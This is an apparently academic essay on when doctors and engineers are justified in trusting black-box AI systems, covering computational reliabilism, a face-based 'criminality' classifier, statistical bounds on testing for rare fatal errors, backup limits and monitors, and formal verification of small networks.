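**Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions. Suppose doctors dose one drug by a simple rule, 75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. A patient with 1.8 square metres should get 135 milligrams, and developers can check that dose-AI comes close to the rule for ordinary patients. Validation compares the answers with data about the world, which is harder for a dose than for a diagnosis. A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, but if she received 135 milligrams, nobody knows how she would have done on 150. Developers could treat doctors' past doses as the correct answers, but this would measure agreement with doctors. Or they could look at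 the side effects and survival of patients who happened to receive about the dose that dose-AI would have chosen.

**Robustness analysis** tests whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of how developers built it. For example, changing the patient's recorded weight from 70 to 71 kilograms should hardly change her dose. Developers can also retrain the network from new random starting weights. If one version gives 135 milligrams and another gives 180, at least one of the answers depends on an accident of training. Even if all the versions agree, they may share a mistake that comes from using the same records.

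**A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations** covers the methods behind a program as well as the program itself, since programmers tend to keep techniques that work and drop those that fail. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Developers who know this history would add a separate limit to dose-AI that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the network's output.

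Of the indicators of reliability, Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on experts, who often have the final say. Oncologists would help to choose the data for dose-AI, judge whether its doses make sense and decide where it can be used. Their judgement may hold only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the choices of local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark.

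Checking the four indicators doesn't require reading the network's weights. According to this theory, if dose-AI does well on all four, an oncologist is justified in believing that 135 milligrams is the right dose, even though she can't say why it isn't 150.

### The later theory

In his 2026 chapter Durán extends the theory to machine learning in general and sorts the indicators into three types:

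- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, and most of what the original list covered.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns how far the system builds in accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and the other ways in which scientific communities come to accept or reject a system's outputs.

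His main example of a reliable system is BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Its search method had worked well elsewhere, which is an indicator of the first type. It also used a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, an indicator of the second type. Other researchers then objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with already weak immune systems. The team accepted limits on when its result held, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán counts this debate as an indicator of the third type, and holds that good performance and good science are not enough without it.

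He also imagines a twin system that arrives at baricitinib from patterns in data alone. He calls it "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks researchers should not believe its output until they have connected it to what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. This demand is hard to reconcile with London's defence of black boxes and his example of aspirin. The Taiwanese model that analyses heart traces also learned mostly from data, and patients whose doctors received its alerts died less often. Durán can reply that a trial supplies the missing support from outside the model. But then the trial justifies relying on the alerts, and would do so with or without a theory inside the model.

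Durán also acknowledges that reliability indicators come in degrees, may conflict, and can lose their value as better ones appear, and that he does not rank or weight them. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about dose-AI and still disagree about whether it is reliable.

### The regress argument

The obvious alternative is to ask for transparency. Durán and Jongsma argue that it would not give doctors what they want. By transparency they mean a second algorithm that makes the first one interpretable. Suppose a black box, A, classifies skin lesions, and an explaining program, P, links the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's answers. P produces a heat map or a decision tree, and the doctor comes to believe that she knows how A works. Their argument then runs as follows:

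1. P is also an algorithm, and for all the doctor knows it is as opaque as A. It may ignore variables that A relied on, or group cases in a misleading way.
2. She is therefore justified in accepting P's account of A only if something shows that P is transparent.
3. If that takes another program, the same question arises about the new one.

Transparency, they conclude, moves the problem from A to P and leaves it unsolved.

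The argument does not apply to models that people can read directly. A doctor using qSOFA has no second program to worry about, because the three questions are the whole computation. Durán and Jongsma object that building interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy such models would lose, which researchers have to measure for each task.

Even where there is a second program, computational reliabilism offers a way to stop the regress. If P attributes A's answer to the colour of a mole, researchers can change the colour in the image and see whether A's answer changes. Suppose they try this on a thousand images and P is right 980 times. By the standard that Durán and Jongsma apply to A, the doctor would then be justified in believing P, though nobody has looked inside P either. Their argument gives good reason to distrust an untested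 explaining program, but a tested one can meet the same standard as dose-AI.

A critic could raise a similar regress against the theory by asking for evidence that the validation tests are reliable, and then for evidence to support that evidence. But this chain can be short, because people can count how many diagnoses a biopsy confirmed without using another black box.

### From belief to treatment

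Durán and Jongsma limit their conclusion to belief. They say a justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Suppose a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the same output, and its reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* similarly argues that where a decision needs moral justification, people have to build sound human procedures around the machine's outputs.

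This division suits a risk estimate better than it suits dose-AI. Anyone who believes that 135 milligrams is the right dose has already accepted some sickness or nerve damage in return for a better chance of killing the tumour. Two patients with identical bodies might want different doses. To keep belief separate from treatment, dose-AI would have to estimate the benefits and side effects of several doses and leave the choice to the patient and her doctor. Similarly, Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should rank the suitable treatments instead of naming only one, and that doctors or the system should add information about risks.

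### The exchange of 2021

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published commentaries on the article in the same year. One of them, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), points out that the article seems to contradict itself. The article's abstract describes computational reliabilism as a theory that "does not require transparency", but a later passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable.

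If transparency is necessary, no opaque system can pass, and the article's main thesis is false. The same passage describes transparency as an indicator that would contribute to a system's overall reliability. If it is only one indicator among several, other strong evidence can make up for its absence. This reading is consistent with the thesis, but it means "necessary" was the wrong word.

Durán and Jongsma do not discuss the sentence in their *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They repeat that their theory is a genuine alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm's inner workings, which fits the weaker reading. They also stress that the list of indicators can be extended, possibly with estimates of a system's own uncertainty, which another commentator, Thomas Grote, had discussed.

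Véliz and colleagues also argue that the original indicators would miss a kind of overtreatment that only randomised trials would reveal. Suppose a system learns that patients from a certain postal district often have severe cancers because of a toxic factory there. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may start to rate their cancers as more serious than they are. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody notices, because no one can observe what a tumour would have done after it has been removed. Their list is open, so Durán and Jongsma could add trials to it. But if they can add an indicator whenever someone finds a failure that the others missed, the theory gives little guidance on which tests a hospital should demand before the failure occurs.

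### What lies inside the system

A more basic objection is that external evidence can't be enough, because a machine's reliability depends on its internal features. Alvarado (2024) makes this argument in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. He also questions how the indicators' credibility transfers to a system, and raises a problem about opacity and error. On this last point, Schmidt and Blatt agree with him that people need some information about how a system works to get an idea of where its errors might come from.

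Defenders of Durán's view can distinguish what makes a system reliable from what shows that it is reliable. A nurse can find out that a thermometer is accurate by comparing it with others, without knowing what is in it. This answers the objection as long as she uses the thermometer in the conditions in which she tested it. But mercury freezes at about −39°C, so someone who knows that the thermometer contains mercury can predict that it will fail in a Siberian winter, even though it has passed every test in a heated ward. Nobody knows a comparable fact about neural networks that would predict where they fail, so hospitals find out mostly by trying them.

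Durán's later theory also relies on internal features more than its name suggests. He first uses BenevolentAI's graph of diseases, genes and drugs to illustrate transparency, because it lets people see why the program favoured baricitinib over other drugs. He later counts the same graph as an indicator of reliability. The evidence for reliability then comes partly from inside the program, because someone has to know how a program is built to know that it has accepted science built into it, even if they need not follow every step.

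### Which cases count

Durán follows the philosopher William Alston in calling a method reliable if it would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases". Whether a method is reliable therefore depends heavily on which cases are appropriate. Epistemologists have long faced a related difficulty called the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a person who sees a computer. That person is using visual perception, visual perception in good conditions, and visual perception in good conditions at that place and time. These processes may differ in reliability, and reliabilists have to specify which one determines whether the belief is justified.

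Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows that how reliable an AI system appears depends heavily on the range of inputs considered. An image classifier may be more than 90% accurate on its test images, but nearly every classifier is unreliable over all possible images, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless and few classifiers have an output for "I don't know". Restricting the range to realistic pictures doesn't solve the problem. Buijsman cites an experiment in which researchers rotated images of vehicles that a classifier had recognised perfectly in their usual positions. The classifier got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

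Reliability can also differ greatly between ordinary cases. Programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph were correct about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% of the time for the group on which they did worst. Buijsman thinks a user can be justified in believing such a program about a white man but not about a Black woman. He proposes measuring reliability over cases that resemble the present one in both the input and the content of the answer. The content matters because a classifier may be good at recognising teapots but bad at recognising printers.

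Suppose developers test dose-AI on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have healthy kidneys and 100 have kidney disease. It gives a suitable dose to 891 of the first group and 70 of the second, so it is right for 96.1% of patients overall. For a patient with kidney disease, the relevant figure is 70%, and an oncologist who relies on the overall figure will be far too confident in the dose.

Someone has to decide which patients are similar. Buijsman mentions a distance measure that computer scientists use for this, which in simplified form is:

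distance = sum, over all features, of (difference between two cases ÷ typical spread of that feature)

If the typical spread is 10 years for age and 20 units for kidney function, two patients who differ by 10 years and 40 units have a distance of 1 + 2 = 3. A hospital can calculate this without examining the network's inner workings. But it must choose the features and the cut-off itself, and Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large without being too large. If the range is too wide, results for other patients obscure those for patients with kidney disease. As it narrows, fewer test cases remain, until the hospital is judging dose-AI on two or three patients. A network may also treat two cases differently even if they are close by this measure. Buijsman notes that changing a single pixel can completely change a classifier's answer.

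### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt accept that computational reliabilism can work in some circumstances, but think its defenders attribute reliability to the wrong thing. The theory is about when people's beliefs are justified, and a person's belief depends on how she interprets an output as well as on the output itself. Their main example is a rescue robot that helps emergency services deal with dangers such as dirty bombs. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice will think there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the map.

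The same holds for dose-AI. Of its 1,000 doses, 39 were wrong, so a novice who accepts them all ends up with 39 false beliefs. If an experienced pharmacist spots 25 of the wrong doses but also rejects 5 good ones, she ends up with 19. Her reliability is then 98.1% and the novice's is 96.1%, though both use the same software. A user who rejected more good doses than wrong ones would be less reliable than the program alone.

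In the preprint of his chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defined justified belief in terms of a reliable algorithm. In the published version, he changed this to a reliable "algorithmic system", which includes the algorithm's social setting. Durán and Jongsma wrote in their 2021 response that doctors should, at a minimum, understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Schmidt and Blatt reply that Durán has not worked out what follows from the change. One consequence is that a hospital can't rely on another hospital's evidence of reliability unless their staff have similar training.

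They also object that the theory sets no threshold, so "most of the time" could mean 51%. They think the threshold should rise with the stakes, and illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. On a Friday you see a long queue at your bank and decide to come back the next day, because you remember it being open on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they might say you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, even though your evidence is the same.

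Weighing benefit against harm, as Holm does, can supply a threshold. Suppose that each good dose from dose-AI brings one unit of benefit over usual care, and each bad one does 30 units of harm. If p is the share of good doses, using the system is worthwhile when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 30, that is, when p > 30/31, or about 96.8%.

The pharmacist meets this threshold, but the novice does not. If a bad dose does 300 units of harm, the threshold is 99.7% and neither of them meets it. The calculation uses average harm, so it works badly when a few errors are far worse than the rest.

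Some philosophers would object that stakes affect what people should do, not what they are justified in believing. Durán and Jongsma could say this too, since they separate belief from treatment. The novice would then be justified in believing the dose is correct but wrong to give it. The result is the same for her patient, but the theory becomes less useful, because knowing that a belief is justified would not tell a doctor whether the system is good enough for her purpose.

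Most patients and many doctors can't collect evidence about reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them, and to examine both the software and the training its users receive. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This provides some transparency, though far less than a full account of how a network reaches each answer, and Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism can't avoid the issue of transparency entirely.

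### A classifier said to detect criminals

Durán tests the theory on a notorious case. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained several programs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom were convicted or wanted. Durán reports that their neural network scored 0.9540, which he takes to mean that it classified faces correctly "approximately 95% of the time". He argues that transparency might lead people to believe the network's outputs, while computational reliabilism shows that the network is unreliable.

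Durán's figure is wrong. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which reprints the original study, give 0.9540 as the AUC, the share of criminal and non-criminal pairs in which the network scored the criminal higher. The network classified 89.51% of the men correctly and got about 195 wrong, roughly twice as many as his figure implies. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

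The mistake weakens his case against transparency, but not his main point that high accuracy is not enough. He treats the AUC as one of the network's inner functions, and says it is circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. But researchers calculate an AUC by comparing outputs with known labels, which is validation, one of his own indicators of reliability. The example therefore shows a failure of validation and gives no evidence against examining how the network works.

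Wu and Zhang had done much of what the technical indicators require. Three other kinds of program performed only somewhat worse than the network. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the programs had not just memorised the photographs. When they added visible noise to the images to mask traces of particular cameras, the network still got 76.88% right. Its design came from AlexNet, a celebrated image classifier, so the method also had a good track record.

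Durán uses indicators of his second type to reject the system. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and Wu and Zhang's categories had no connection with criminology, psychology or law. He can make this objection without looking inside the network. However, a lack of theory doesn't prove the system wrong, because networks sometimes find real patterns that nobody expected, such as the difference between men's and women's retinas. Experts in 2016 could have called the claim implausible, but they would have needed more than that to show it was false.

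Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the criminals' photographs in Wu and Zhang's data came from the police and the non-criminals' from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would also separate the two groups. Such a difference is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the condition being predicted. Wu and Zhang's test with random labels could not detect a shortcut like this, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the sources as well as with the faces. Wu and Zhang say that most of the non-criminals' pictures were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, and that they could not control for social class.

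To show how easily this can happen, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another collection. It correctly classified 95.86% of the images held back for testing. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The experiment shows that a classifier can score this well without having learned anything about crime, and that one test on photographs from a new source can reveal the failure. It doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network used the same shortcut, because Bowyer and colleagues tested a classifier they had built themselves.

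Wu and Zhang also provide a second reason for rejecting the system, which Durán doesn't use. To calm fears about their work, they calculated how likely a man is to be a criminal if the network flags him. They assumed that it flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals. For 100,000 men, this gives:

| | Criminal | Not criminal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 6,975 | 7,295 |
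| Not flagged | 40 | 92,665 | 92,705 |
| Total | 360 | 99,640 | 100,000 |

Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men (4.4%) are criminals, so a police officer who believed the network whenever it flagged someone would be wrong about 96% of the time, even if it had learned something real about faces. Her belief would be unjustified by Goldman's original standard, and she could work this out without knowing any criminology or having access to the network. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

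The table also shows a flaw in defining a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. The network would be right about 92,985 of the 100,000 men, or 93%, because nearly all of them are innocent and it clears most of them. It therefore meets the definition even though its accusations are almost always false. Buijsman's proposal avoids this flaw by measuring reliability separately for outputs with similar content.

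People can therefore reject the face classifier without seeing how it works, provided that someone knows where the photographs came from and thinks of the right test. Seeing how it works might have raised the suspicion sooner. Bowyer and colleagues think that if people could ask such an algorithm how it reached its conclusions, the answers would make no sense, and its creators might then notice the flaw. Something similar happened when Wu and Zhang published composite faces of the criminals and non-criminals. Some critics thought the non-criminals had a hint of a smile, and suggested that the programs were only telling smiling men from unsmiling ones. Wu and Zhang disagreed, but said the criticism had given them a new angle from which to examine their work.

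## How much testing can show about rare fatal errors

Accuracy is measured by counting every error equally, however much harm it does. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that this is a problem for any theory that bases justified belief on a high share of correct outputs. Suppose a forensic laboratory's program has matched thousands of faces to the right suspects, then identifies an innocent man as a murderer. The program's accuracy hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks the laboratory may have lost its grounds for relying on it, just as one outrageous mistake can make people doubt that an expert knows the subject. He called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors"; a shorter name is serious rare errors.

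### Durán's reply

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that the objection is a real challenge to computational reliabilism. He answers that a serious rare error need not end trust in a system for good. The right response depends on what went wrong:

- If the error was random, such as a one-off fault in the computation, people were unlucky and may go on regarding the system as reliable. To find out, they run it again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic.
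- If conditions have changed, they should suspend their judgement. A face-recognition program that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic may misidentify people in surgical masks. Its users can trust it again when the masks come off or when developers have adapted it.
- If the evidence for reliability was of the wrong kind, they should revise their judgement. Durán's example is again Wu and Zhang's face classifier.
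- If nobody had thought to look for the relevant evidence, scientific and public debate should settle the matter, and may override the other indicators. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

Few of the errors that worry doctors can be excused as bad luck. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so if dose-AI, the imaginary chemotherapy program, calculates a fatal dose for a patient, it will calculate the same dose on a second run. Nearly all such errors are therefore systematic by Durán's test.

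His other conditions require someone to find out why the error happened. He discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers had reused that code from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Investigators traced the failure to one conversion in the code. An error in a neural network can't be traced to a line of code in this way, and if nobody can tell whether it came from changed conditions or from a flaw that was always there, they don't know whether to suspend trust in the system or give it up.

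So Durán mostly adds a requirement to his theory rather than answering the objection. People who rely on a black box must also know the limits of their evidence and be able to diagnose failures. Most of his conditions concern what a hospital should believe after the first patient has died, and he concedes that they probably don't cover every case. But he fairly criticizes Humphreys, who seems to let a single grave error disqualify a system. That standard would disqualify every surgeon too. A hospital needs to know how often grave errors happen and whether the alternative would produce fewer.

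Accuracy can point the wrong way here. Suppose program A gets 98% of doses right and program B gets 99% right, but A's mistakes are mostly slight, while one in fifty of B's is fatal:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses per 100,000 patients | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong doses that are fatal | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Deaths per 100,000 patients | 2 | 20 |
| Expected wrong doses in a test on 1,000 patients | 20 | 10 |
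| Expected deaths in the same test | 0.02 | 0.2 |

B makes half as many mistakes as A, but its mistakes kill ten times as many people. A test on 1,000 patients would probably show that B is more accurate, but there is an 82% chance that it would include none of B's fatal errors, in which case the hospital would choose B.

### What a perfect record shows

A larger test helps, and elementary statistics gives the size it needs to be. Suppose dose-AI treats n patients without a single fatal dose. If p is the true chance of a fatal dose, and each patient is an independent trial, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

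chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out makes the chance exactly 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 patients have received no fatal dose, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. A program with a flawless test record could therefore cause as many as 30 deaths a year in a health service that treats 100,000 patients a year. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developers would need three million patients, about 28 times as many as took part in the Swedish mammography trial. If one patient in the test dies, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

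The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a perfect record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% is not the probability that the system is safe. That probability also depends on what people knew before the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft software long before machine learning. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. By the rule above, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system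 that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it takes to test such software as a black box. If a system fails at the allowed rate of once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

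Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. Testing exposes the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

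A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, whereas a hospital may request only a few doses a day, so a computer can test medical software on years of requests in minutes. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second could show that a program receiving one input a day meets an aviation-style target. But testers must also check whether each output is right, which can take much longer than running the program. Even if Dose-AI calculated a million doses in an afternoon, testers would still have to work out which of them would have been fatal.

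Littlewood and Strigini describe the same limit in terms of prediction. If someone starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, they must have practically believed the program could do it before the test began.

Since nobody can run the test, regulators have had to rely on other evidence. The standard for aircraft software at the time told developers how to specify, write and check their programs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later criticised it for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting insufficient evidence because sufficient evidence could not be obtained. They also found that requirements had become stricter. An emergency protection system for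 a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for an earlier reactor. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability this way.

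In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning that covers systems which assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. A good test record alone would not satisfy the agency, which asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and document how they trained the system.

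### Driverless cars

Road deaths are common enough to count, which makes cars a better test of the argument than airliners. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they match this rate. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

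That is the best case, because some of the cars will be in fatal crashes. The fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they are much easier to study. A fleet that caused no injuries would need 3.9 million miles, or two months, to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries.

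In December 2025 the software engineer Derek Jones called such calculations silly, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before its mass release. Data from a large fleet on public roads can show this afterwards, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. He compared this with aviation, where records show that most large airliners have been very safe, but the regulator has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

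In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock use, that distance would produce an average of about 44 reported injuries but only 0.6 deaths. This is enough driving to reveal a large difference in injuries, but drivers with the average human death rate would cover the same distance without a death more than half the time. To support a claim about deaths, the taxis would have to drive nearly five times as far without a single death. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills, as program B does.

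### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. If 10,000 doses went to 500 patients, twenty each, and a patient's genes determine whether the program's doses are dangerous, the test is closer to 500 trials than to 10,000, and the bound is then 3 in 500, twenty times higher.

The figures also depend on the assumption that neither the system nor the conditions of its use change. A new version of the software needs a new record. Strictly, so does a new hospital, because dataset shift can alter the failure rate even if the software stays the same. Strigini agrees that these assumptions are normally wrong, but thinks the calculation is still useful because it gives the most that a record could show in ideal conditions, and many safety claims exceed even that.

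Simulation can supply many trials under fixed conditions. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. However, the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had largely removed the shortage of test runs, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct could be trusted.

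### Backups and monitors

If testing can't show that one system is reliable enough, engineers can combine several. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance that the system fails on a given run is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. Testers could then establish each program's failure rate and calculate the system's from those rates, without looking inside any of the programs.

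This depends on the programs failing independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks trained on data from the same patients would also have this problem. Testers can't easily measure how often programs fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence implies, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

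A backup is more convincing when it is much simpler than the system it guards. For dose-AI, it might be the separate limit on the maximum dose that the Therac-25 overdoses suggest. This limit needs only a few lines of code, so people can read it and may become confident that it has no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that, in essence, the chance that both parts of such a design fail is no more than the chance that the complex part fails multiplied by the chance that the simple part is imperfect. If dose-AI proposes a dose above the maximum for one patient in 10,000, and reviewers are 99% sure that the limit works perfectly, the chance that such a dose gets through is at most one in a million. Testing on 30,000 patients could support the first number, whereas testing the combined system directly would take three million patients.

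The network can stay a black box in this arrangement, but someone has to check how the limit works. The limit also blocks only the errors its designers foresaw. For example, a dose below the maximum can still kill a patient whose kidneys are failing.

Monitors go further than a fixed limit by judging each case. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a driverless car in which one channel plans the route, another checks the plan, and a third brings the car to a safe stop if the check fails. The monitor can err by braking for no reason or by missing a danger. Needless braking is harder to count because nobody sees what would have happened if the car had kept going, so analysts have to reconstruct it from recorded data.

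Salako and Muhammad ask how a single failure affects an assessor's confidence if she allows for the worst case consistent with what she knew beforehand. Suppose she knew only that the monitor's total failure rate could not be lower than some tiny figure. If the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, her confidence falls to zero, and no amount of perfect driving afterwards restores it. This is because her earlier knowledge allowed that a good monitor practically never fails in this way, so the failure may mean that the monitor isn't good. If she also had evidence that even good monitors occasionally miss a danger, some finite number of correct decisions would restore her confidence.

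This is close to a mathematical version of Humphreys's objection. One error can justify giving up on a system permanently, but whether it does depends on what people know about how good systems fail and on what they record. An assessor who logs only "failure", without the type, can regain her confidence after enough correct decisions, and may end up trusting a monitor that a fuller log would have given her reason to doubt.

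### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics makes this role of earlier knowledge explicit. It starts with a probability that the system is safe, the prior, and updates it with the test results. Zhao and colleagues apply a cautious form of the method to driverless cars. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the car is then only just worse than a human, since such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death,

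confidence = 0.9 × S / (0.9 × S + 0.1 × H)

where S is the chance that the very safe car would have covered n miles without a death, and H is the same chance for the car that is slightly worse than a human. At 69 million miles, S is 0.99 and H is 0.47, which gives a confidence of 95%. Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million miles. But if the engineers start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

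The saving comes entirely from the prior, so the prior needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. A company's past success is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n. That person should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). It takes eight successes in a row to reach 90%, and each success must be a system that has proved extremely reliable in use.

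An updated version of a car also needs extensive testing of its own. Suppose the first version has covered its 69 million miles. If engineers are 99% sure that an update is no more dangerous, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it still needs about 19 million miles without a death. If the engineers are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original did. After a single death, the cautious method requires 3.9 billion miles to show that a car kills no more than about four people per billion miles, even with the favourable prior.

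### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those no test would reach. The best-known case in machine learning is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a very large table, then compressed the table into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of both aircraft. The output is one of five recommendations: do nothing, or turn gently or sharply to the left or right.

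In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published a method for proving that these networks meet stated requirements. They first write a precise rule, such as that the network must never advise doing nothing when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A program then searches for inputs that would break the rule. The search is possible because each neuron either is active, passing on the sum it receives, or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula that it can check for all inputs at once. There could be up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active neurons, too many to check one by one, so the program tries to rule out large groups of them together. The researchers proved that networks obeyed several such rules, and in at least one case found inputs for which a network broke a rule.

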